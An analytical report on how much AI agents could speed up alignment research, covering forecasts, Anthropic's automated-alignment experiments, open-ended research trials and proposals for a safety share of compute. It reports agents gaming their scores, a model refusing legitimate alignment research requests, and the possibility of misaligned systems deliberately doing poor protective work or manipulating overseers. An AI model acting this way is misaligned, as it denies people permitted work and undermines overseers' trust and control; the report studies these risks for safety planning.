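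Alignment theory is rated 10 out of 10 for needing little compute. That rating supplies nearly three quarters of its overall score of 4.04, which would be 1.60 if the average left compute out. A weighted average lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another, but it probably shouldn't here, because a field gains little from needing less compute if nobody can tell whether its ideas are right. The 1.60 is therefore the more informative score for alignment theory. Needing less compute does help in control or interpretability, where experiments give some feedback.

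The forecaster spent about a week on the model and warns that the results depend on uncertain ratings and weights. The model leaves out how well people can divide the work, where human researchers would be a bottleneck, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between areas. It therefore doesn't account for Soares's argument, which would probably put alignment theory even lower. More capable AI could also speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, in which case their order would hardly matter. The scores don't measure the size of a speedup, so an area with twice the score wouldn't necessarily speed up twice as much.

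Cotra's experience also suggests this. AI helps her friends in machine learning much more than it helps her, because her work consists of unusual strategic questions and decisions about grants. She expects AI systems to be worse at tasks that are less like machine learning and software engineering, and told 80,000 Hours that these might include moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. As a possible remedy, she suggests that systems good at AI R&D could work on their own weaknesses, and that people could have them build an AI that is good at moral philosophy. That would use up part of the window, and the builders would still need some way to recognize good moral philosophy.

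### An estimate that fell within two months

A single project can also contain both easy and hard problems. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated how much AI could speed up work on parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a model's internal numbers into parts that people can understand. The researcher had once thought that a 10x speedup of safety research would require AI systems so capable that they might well seize power, but working with AI agents changed that view.

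The team spent most of its time repeating the same cycle. They tried their current method on toy models (tiny networks built for study) with many different settings, looked at the measurements, and worked out what might be going wrong. Then they either tried more settings or changed the method. With more than 20 possible changes to test, there were soon too many combinations for people to run and read through.

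Many AI agents could do a few rounds of this on their own and give the researchers a short list of results and ideas. The researcher thought that existing models were too weak to design good changes to the method, though a poor suggestion might still give an expert a good idea. Even if AI models stopped improving, 6 to 12 months of work on better tools would make the project 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Somewhat more capable models might make it 10 times as fast.

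Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimated speedup from tools to 1.5–2x. The project had moved from toy models to real ones. A round of experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The team had to think much harder about which experiments were worth running.

A 3x to 5x speedup means that tools save between two thirds and four fifths of the time, and a 1.5x to 2x speedup means between a third and a half. Both estimates are one person's judgment, and METR's trial with programmers showed how unreliable such judgments can be. The revision is still useful because the subject, people and purpose of the research stayed the same. The estimate fell because feedback became slower and less clear. Forecasts based on toy problems may therefore be too high, even for clearly experimental research.

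### Finding the right question

People also have to decide what to test. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that this is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. Africa's team has its own research program and also takes part in decisions about funding. He distinguishes four kinds of work and, in March 2026, made a forecast for each:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
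|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear plan | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | AI systems could work alone for about a week at a time by mid-2027, if recent trends continue |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | About 2x, with no sudden jump within 18 months |
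| Strategic judgment | Deciding which line of research deserves more people | Help at the margins; probably the last to be automated |

Formalization means turning a vague worry into a precise question that researchers can work on. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions of deception, but Africa expects a person will still have to judge which one captures the original worry. His forecast of no sudden jump covers the period until September 2027, and several forecasters expect the window may have opened by then.

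Africa admits that there is little evidence for this. He knows of no good benchmark for formalization. His best evidence is that researchers in three of his team's five research programs say they have not yet found the right precise questions.

He also expected mathematical and theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning. He relied on results from early 2026, when the best models solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and 37.5% of those in the hardest tier. By September, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared the hardest tier saturated. The lag therefore looks doubtful, at least for well-posed problems.

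Progress in mathematics doesn't remove the bottleneck, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that a definition of honesty captures the kind of honesty people care about. Carlsmith thinks much of the value of formal alignment research lies in such definitions, which people can evaluate only by thinking about them. Faster proofs would make good definitions more valuable but not much easier to find.

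If formalization speeds up only 2x, it could limit how much a whole project speeds up. Suppose formalization and judgment take half of a project's time and speed up 2x, while everything else speeds up 20x. The project then goes 1 ÷ (0.5/2 + 0.5/20), or about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only 4 times as fast.

If AI systems double the speed of formalization, a one-year window yields two years' worth of work, one of which people would have done anyway. One extra year of human work before the window would therefore add as much as the AI systems do. For research that speeds up 10x, matching their contribution would take nine extra years. This supports Cotra's advice to specialize now in what AI systems will find hardest. Africa likewise wants his team to concentrate on formalization and judgment.

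Better tools for testing definitions could change Africa's forecast. If AI systems could quickly work out what each definition of deception predicts about a model's behavior, researchers could compare those predictions with experiments, and formalization would become more like ordinary technical work. Africa also thinks AI systems might match research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, by searching through many options. If so, their taste could improve suddenly.

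### Philosophy and the order of work

Some conceptual questions may never become testable. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses the philosophy AI systems will have to do when they apply human concepts to unfamiliar situations. For example, people formed their rough idea of manipulation by dealing with one another. A superintelligence could influence them in ways they have never encountered and perhaps could not understand. It would have to judge which of these count as manipulation, in a way people would accept.

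Carlsmith separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability by default, because they will understand how people reason about ethics. The harder problem is getting a system to reason that way when it does its work. Lack of ability could still be a problem during the window, since the early systems people want to use for safety research may not have it yet.

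Philosophy may also be harder to check than other conceptual research. People can compare old forecasts with what happened, and they can test a method of arguing for safety on systems that could do little harm if the argument were wrong. They have no comparable test for ethics. Ethical questions may not have answers that all intelligent beings would reach, in which case an AI system would have to learn specifically human ways of thinking about them. Carlsmith thinks people can approach the problem with much the same methods as other conceptual research, but that it may need special care.

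A low speedup in philosophy matters less if people can postpone most philosophical work. Carlsmith suggests first building AI systems that follow instructions and don't try to escape human control. Recognizing the worst behavior, such as killing people or escaping from a company's computers, takes little philosophy. The instruction-following systems could do experimental research and, in his view, a good deal of conceptual research too, including arguments for the safety of new systems. People could then use them to work on the questions that depend more closely on human values.

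He makes an exception for manipulation. The AI systems that help with this research will probably be able to manipulate the people they work for, so those people need an adequate answer to the problem of manipulation before they rely on that help.

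## What safety research have AI systems done so far?

Most forecasts of how much AI systems will speed up safety research rely on people's judgment of what the systems will be good at. In 2026, researchers began to test such judgments by giving AI agents whole research problems and comparing the results with human work. The agents did very well when they had a score to measure their progress, and badly when they had to judge it themselves.

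One safety researcher distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI systems carry out a process that people have designed, such as writing thousands of questions to test whether a model flatters its users. In research automation, they do the research itself, including coming up with ideas. Before these experiments, the researcher thought AI systems could already run many safety pipelines but doubted they were good enough to do research.

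### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike was one of the coauthors. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the advanced AI. The small model judged which of two chat answers people would prefer, often wrongly, and the larger model learned from those judgments. The aim was for the student to become better than its teacher, as measured by

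performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

As a made-up example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, another student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 0.97. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

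If both authors worked full time, they put in 14 person-days. The nine agents got a much better result in five days, so together they were worth at least 14 ÷ 5, or 2.8 researchers, which is about 0.3 per agent. The figure could be far higher, because nobody knows how long the two authors would have needed to reach 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, including the training runs. The authors' 14 days would cost about the same, $16,800, assuming eight-hour days and the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study.

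The result only partly carried over to other settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, while the second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data used in their experiments. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

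Anthropic warned in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that the agents were not "general-purpose alignment scientists" and that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote in Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played, but they also chose the problem, built the tests and kept closing the loopholes that the agents found.

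### Ten faults that benchmarks can measure

In August, Chen and colleagues went from one problem to ten, all faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattery, or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, wrote down a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, got back a score, and then tried again. The rules barred it from training the small model on a stronger model's answers.

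A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which penalizes methods that do poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on.

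Some of the safety gains may have made the models less useful. The models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study disqualified methods that damaged general abilities, but its tests were too small to detect most drops of less than 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

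Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary treats this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals. The agents made about 150 scored attempts at each fault, and taking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the top-scoring attempt look better than it is.

In the work on deception, the agents' winning methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%. Yet the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap without any testing. The two best ideas were also similar, since both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Nobody knows how well the six researchers would have done with 150 attempts.

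The figures still allow a rough estimate of how many researchers an agent could replace. Each of the seven faults received about four human proposals, which together took up to 34 hours of work. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents took 32 agent-hours to beat the best of those proposals. An agent would then do about as much per hour as a researcher and, because it works around the clock, replace about 4.5 full-time researchers. Running the model for 32 hours at $4 an hour costs $128, compared with about $5,100 for 34 hours of the researchers' time.

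This rate is a poor guide to AI labor in general. At this rate, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would do the work of 135,000 researchers, but the productivity gains reported in surveys implied the equivalent of only 400 to 11,000 if 1,000 people directed the agents. The benchmark problems could be scored quickly and automatically, which probably isn't true of most of Anthropic's work.

The $4 an hour also excludes the human work of making the problems scorable. People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks per fault, they read 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected.

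### What extra attempts were worth

More AI labor means more attempts, so a forecaster needs to know how much safety the later attempts add. Chen and colleagues have some evidence from Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, an AI model invents situations meant to provoke a fault and grades the response from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, compared with 5.4 for a method from the middle of the agents' ranking and 5.7 for the winning method. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order.

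Getting to the middle of the ranking therefore brought nearly all the benefit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, so they leave the explanation open. The benchmarks may have been unable to guide further improvement, or small models may be unable to get much safer. In either case, a forecast that counted every rise in the benchmark score as a gain in safety would be too high.

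Agents given only one benchmark to improve did worse still. On prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second one they had not seen, and made the model worse on a third. Extra labor helps little if people haven't built enough different tests to guide it.

The two Anthropic studies had conflicting results on whether the agents need people to suggest ideas. In the April study, agents that each started from a different, vaguely worded direction beat a team that started without any. In the August study, 30 runs that began from a human proposal did no better than 30 that began without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts their approaches were no more varied than those of other teams. The August comparison is stronger evidence because it had many more runs, but it covers faults that have a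 large published literature. On flattery, for example, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

### Slower experiments and stronger models

The agents could make 150 attempts because each one was quick and needed little computing. Training all 1,601 methods in the August study took at most about 800 GPU-hours. When Chen and colleagues moved to models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, they gave twelve agents eight GPUs each for a week. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours per model, or about 20 times as much. The agents again reduced ten faults together.

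Some faults may also take longer to observe. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. They worry that alignment research will then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If each test takes three days, an agent can run about 120 in a row during a one-year window. In the August study, each agent ran about 30 in two days. Running more tests at once would help but would require more chips.

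Chen and colleagues also tried something close to what companies plan to do during crunch time. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

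Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This appears to refer to the number of training examples, about 2,400, rather than the speed of the research. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit score that the study reported. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas successive models could be much further apart in a fast takeoff. Still, the experiment shows that an AI system can do useful alignment work on a model slightly stronger than itself, which had been mostly an assumption.

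### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on problems that had no score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results as they would any submission.

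One question came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including David Africa. It was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to safety research. The other question was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credits for GPUs.

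The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that people had to fix. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers were impressed with the agents' reading of the literature and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to the ones the reviewers had started from themselves. But they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

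The agents went wrong after their first ideas ran into trouble. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other used small or artificial datasets to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Neither looked again for a better approach, though both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

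Criticism didn't help the agents much. The AI reviewers they could consult found many of the weaknesses human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But the study had two bad papers and no good ones, so it can't show whether the reviewers could tell the difference or would have rejected any paper.

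Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check whether the failure was specific to one model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and did find a realistic dataset.

These results can't be converted into a number of researcher-equivalents, because a rejected paper doesn't replace any particular amount of a researcher's time, and nobody measured how many hours the engineering would have saved the original researchers. The work still had some value. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which the reviewers considered potentially interesting.

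Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. But the scores were not borderline, and the reviews are public, so others can check them. A more important limitation is that the models keep improving. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

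Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who made a prediction about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People who forecast from older models' abilities could easily make the same mistake.

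### How much of the research did the agents do?

The distinction between pipelines and research helps to explain why the same model could do so well in one study and so badly in another:

| Work | What people supplied | What AI systems supplied | Kind of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audits | The fault, instructions and grading rules | Test conversations and grades | Pipeline |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | The problem, the score and vague starting directions | Methods, experiments and analysis | Research inside a fixed test |
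| Ten faults (Chen and colleagues) | The faults, the benchmarks and the rules | Methods, experiments and analysis | Research inside a fixed test |
| Unpublished papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | The question | Methods, experiments, and decisions about what counts as good evidence | Open-ended research |

The audits are the clearest example of a pipeline already in use. In the runs on larger models, they tested each new version in 548 conversations, far more than people could conduct and grade by hand every time an agent submitted a version.

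The Anthropic experiments fall between the two kinds. The agents came up with their own ideas rather than just running a pipeline, but people had already defined success. A forecaster can reasonably assume that AI systems will supply a great deal of labor for safety problems where people have defined success in advance. It is much less certain how many problems people can do this for, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

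### Benchmarks and conceptual problems

Most of the public tests of AI systems' research ability that Kirgis and colleagues list also use automatic scoring. RE-Bench, for example, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. In PostTrainBench, agents try to make small models better at answering questions. This resembles the August study but measures capability instead of safety.

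Benchmarks for safety research have been slower to appear. In 2025, a group of researchers working mainly on interpretability knew of none that tested coding agents on interpretability software. The agents they tried made small mistakes with popular programming packages but often misunderstood what specialist interpretability packages did. The group proposed a benchmark with tasks ranging from printing one measurement from inside a model to replicating a whole paper. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could work to improve a newer benchmark, on finding and repairing sabotage in machine-learning code. Both Anthropic teams have published their code, so others can test new agents on the same problems.

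None of these experiments measures how well AI systems do conceptual research. The April study comes closest in subject, since it concerns supervising systems smarter than people, but human researchers did the conceptual work before the agents started, when they decided that a small model teaching a larger one was a fair stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. An agent's recovering 0.97 of the gap is not evidence that they were right.

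Chen and colleagues chose scored problems partly to avoid the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about, so the good results on those problems don't show that the danger from such errors is small. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that closer monitoring would not remove this danger, because an overseer who is less competent than an agent can watch everything it does and still not know whether its work is right.

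The failures in the Kirgis study are some indirect evidence about how well the agents would do conceptual work. Conceptual research requires throughout the kind of judgment used to decide whether a dataset is suitable for a question, or whether a negative result is informative. The agents lacked that judgment even with experiments to guide them, so they would probably have done no better without any.

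Anthropic hopes that research on the April experiment's subject, how weak supervisors can train strong models, will help agents move from scored problems to unscored ones. If agents found a method that worked in many fields, the company could use it to train AI systems to judge work that has no score, such as a plan for a research project. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a first check on whether one of the agents' methods would work outside the experiment, produced no measurable improvement.

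## How much of the AI labor would go to safety?

In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents did alignment research because people assigned them to it. During crunch time, a company could assign the same agents to build its next model instead. The safety share, the fraction that goes to safety research, may matter more than the total amount of AI labor.

Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of a company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 people, of which only the equivalent of 100 people works on safety. She said that might still be more safety labor than the company had before, but not much compared with how fast everything else would be moving.

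To see what a larger safety share would change, suppose the company replaces its 1,000 human researchers, 50 of them on safety (invented numbers), with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers. Assume that progress in both safety and AI development grows with labor raised to the power 0.3, the exponent implied by Cotra's estimate for AI research, and that AI development has six years of ordinary progress to cover before the window closes.

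| Safety share | Researcher-equivalents on safety | Speedup of safety research | Speedup of AI development | Effective years of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.2x | 4.0x | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.5x | 4.0x | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4.9x | 3.9x | 7.5 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 7.9x | 3.3x | 14.5 |

A bigger AI workforce would not change the last column, because the window would shrink in proportion as safety research sped up. Under these assumptions, the result depends only on how the company divides its labor:

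effective years of safety research = distance × [(AI safety labor ÷ AI capabilities labor) ÷ (human safety staff ÷ human capabilities staff)]^0.3

Safety research gains more than the six years only if its share of AI labor is larger than its old share of human labor, which is 5% here. The total amount of AI labor would matter if the two fields had different exponents, or if something other than the company's own progress determined the length of the window.

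Because extra labor has diminishing returns, moving AI labor to safety slows AI development less than proportionally. Raising the safety share from 0.1% to 10% slows development by about 3%, and raising it to 50% slows it by about a fifth. A slowdown of a fifth is still large in a race. A rival that put all its AI labor into capabilities would make the six years of progress in about 18 months. By then, the company with a 50% share would be more than a year of ordinary progress behind, although its safety research would have gained nearly 12 effective years.

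### Why the share might stay small

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan to use AI for safety fails, the most likely reason is that they never move much of their AI labor to safety. She told 80,000 Hours that they make no quantitative claims about how much of their AI or human labor will go there. When the time comes to move that labor, the companies will be under great pressure to keep up with competitors. Safety would also compete with products that customers want to pay for, and possibly with a company's wish to gain power for itself.

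The interviewer had expected Cotra to name a different cause, that alignment turns out to be extremely hard. She considers that possible but less likely. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques could get useful work out of early AI systems even if people can't trust them. If those techniques failed, misaligned systems might deliberately help with AI development while doing poor work on everything protective, in which case spending a large share of AI labor on safety would achieve little.

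Even if a company redirected a lot of its AI labor, only part of it would go to alignment. Cotra would also use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities, defend against pandemics and help people make better collective decisions. If a company redirected 10% of its AI labor and divided it equally among alignment and these three other uses, each would get 2.5% of the company's AI labor.

She doubts that a large corporation can make such a change suddenly, and would rather see companies raise the share on a schedule as their systems improve. Going from 1% to 16% takes four doublings, so a company could do it in two years by doubling the share every six months. It would also be possible to check at each step whether the company was keeping to the plan.

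### Pledges and published figures

In the best-known pledge, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike's complaint about computing power when he left suggests that the team got less. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the 20% applied only to what it had already secured. If its computing power had grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2% of the new total.

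Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. This is evidence that a company can quickly take people off commercial work. But those fields overlap only partly with safety research, and moving people is only weak evidence of what a company would do with its AI labor.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted computing power that equally served safety and capabilities as capability work.

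If 12% of Cotra's 100,000 human equivalents worked on safety, there would be 12,000 of them instead of 100. In the example above, safety research would gain about 8 effective years. The 12% figure is the best evidence that the share need not be as small as in her illustration, but it comes from one company's own account of a single week, before AI had taken over most of the research. It also measures computing power rather than labor. Safety researchers who study existing models may need fewer chips each, so their share of the labor could be higher than 12%.

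It is also unclear how much of the 12% is research. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same 6 to 12% as going to "safety monitoring". Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take, which required more than a billion screening decisions in August. Screening protects the company now but doesn't produce the methods that people will need for the next generation of systems. If the published share includes much of this screening, the share for research is smaller.

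### How large a share is enough?

"Safety tax" is one safety researcher's term for how much people must invest in safety to stay safe. It depends on how powerful the technology is and how confident people want to be that they are safe. Progress in most technologies hardly affects people's ability to make this investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't make anyone much better at safety research or at negotiating treaties. AI could help with both, so the order in which AI systems learn to do different kinds of work changes the tax.

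Suppose staying safe takes one unit of effective safety labor for every nine units of effective capabilities labor (another invented ratio). The share a company must spend then depends on how productive its AI systems are in the two fields:

| Productivity of AI labor | Safety share needed |
|---|---|
| 10 times higher in safety research | 1% |
| Equal | 10% |
| Twice as high in capabilities research | 18% |
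| 10 times higher in capabilities research | 53% |

A share that is more than enough one year could therefore be far too small the next. Anthropic's 12% would be enough in the first two cases but not in the others. If AI systems remain much worse at conceptual safety research than at engineering, conceptual work could need an even larger share, or no share might be enough.

The same researcher expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would find it hard to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI project, so the tax is still low then. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, somewhat weaker systems will probably have worked out how to align and supervise it, and the tax will have fallen. In between, AI systems may have automated some fields to a superhuman level but not others. Capabilities research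 would probably be among the first fields automated because it is easier to measure.

This account is tentative, as its author acknowledges. Uneven automation could also favor safety, if safety were among the first fields AI automated. If a new design made the earlier alignment methods useless, the tax might not fall at the end. But if the peak comes in the middle, a company that bases its safety share on what its first AI researchers require will need a larger share later, when development is faster and each week of delay means more lost progress. This is a reason to use some of the early AI labor to make safety research easier to automate, and to start negotiating agreements well before the peak.

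### Buying AI labor from outside

Funders outside the AI companies could also direct AI labor to safety. When Cotra gave the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for salaries. She said that in a few years AI systems might do the work better than most of the people it funds, and that the money should then mostly go toward buying access to models or renting chips to run them.

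The amount of labor bought could be large compared with what a company does internally. On the earlier estimate of $60,000 a year for each researcher-equivalent, a billion dollars would buy nearly 17,000 researcher-years, about 170 times the safety labor in Cotra's illustration. The $60,000 covers only the cost of the chips, so a seller would probably charge more.

Chip prices may also rise. In *Import AI 467*, Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter models will make chips more valuable. Patel reasons that if one H100 could run an AI software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. A funder would then pay about as much for the AI engineer as for a human one. At 15 times the current chip price, the billion dollars would buy only about 1,100 researcher-years.

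Cotra suggests that funders protect themselves by owning assets whose value rises with the price of computing power, such as Nvidia shares, or by owning chips and renting them out until crunch time. If the price rises 15-fold, a fund with half its money in assets that rise equally grows eightfold and can still buy 53% of the computing power it could have bought before. A fund with no such assets can buy 7%. Nvidia shares would offer less protection if the profits from scarce chips went to the chips' owners instead of to Nvidia.

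Enough chips exist outside the leading companies, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, though their share may grow. But a funder would also have to persuade a company to let it run the latest models on those chips.

Cotra expects the best models to be for sale at the start of crunch time because the leading companies are close together and need the revenue. The gap between them could widen once AI speeds up its own development. A company three months ahead of its rival has models about 1.2 times as capable if capabilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month. The leader could then sell something slightly better than its rivals' products and keep its best systems for itself. Investors who want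 quarterly profits might prevent this, but Cotra is very uncertain about the later stages.

Safeguards can keep outsiders from using even the models that are for sale. One person who tried to run alignment experiments with a recent Anthropic model gave up because it refused so many AI research requests. This is one anecdote, and the error message didn't explain the refusals. Still, a safeguard against dangerous AI research could easily block safety research too, because the two look similar. Companies could make exceptions for researchers they know, but they would then be deciding which outside safety work gets done.

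Funders face their own obstacles to buying AI labor. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of managers approved it. Cotra doubts that this process would suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. The interviewer pointed out that a funder might also hesitate for a long time for fear of spending its endowment on a false alarm. Cotra recommends that funders test now which parts of their grantees' work AI can do, and track what share of their spending goes to AI so that they can increase that share gradually.

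### What could push the share up

Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research, because customers don't want agents that lie about their work or break into other people's computers. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. The commercial incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice and much weaker for problems that appear only in systems nobody has built yet, where crunch-time research would matter most.

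Several American states require companies to describe and publish their safety practices, but the law so far doesn't require them to devote a particular share of AI labor to safety. Anthropic supported these state laws but now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments have to do more.

Forum user ptd (2026) proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies spend a quarter of their computing power on safety once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, which ptd describes as the strongest public model at the time, scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The proposal attracted little attention, and the comparison with nuclear plants is loose. The trigger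 is also late, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass top human experts at about 210. As ptd concedes, the numbers are far too modest for the danger, and the main purpose is to set a precedent.

Companies could also agree among themselves. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested a contract requiring each to use half its computing power for safety, so that none fell behind the others. Cotra replied that this would probably run into serious antitrust problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and the contract would limit how much computing power each could use to improve its products.

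In September 2026, Amodei wanted the American and other democratic governments to help companies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Altman welcomed federal rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Sharing safety methods is legally easier than agreeing to slow down, but it doesn't remove the pressure to put AI labor into capabilities. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, have signed a statement asking the American government to support developing tools, which they say do not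 yet exist, for slowing progress across the industry.

### Deciding what counts as safety

A law or contract that fixed the share of AI labor going to safety would have to define safety research. The definition matters because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and more useful. Suppose 4% of a company's research has only safety benefits, 12% has both kinds and the rest only improves capabilities. The company could report a safety share of 4% or 16%, and a rule that required 15% would give it a strong reason to report 16%. Cotra also asks how anyone would enforce a rule that half the computing power must go to safety. Auditors would have to ask every team what it was working on and understand the answers well enough to judge them, and she thinks regulators lack the technical staff to do this.

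The most detailed proposal for measuring the split, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would count any use of computing power that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Each company would log what its chips were doing, classify the work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, which would make it riskier to hide capabilities research there.

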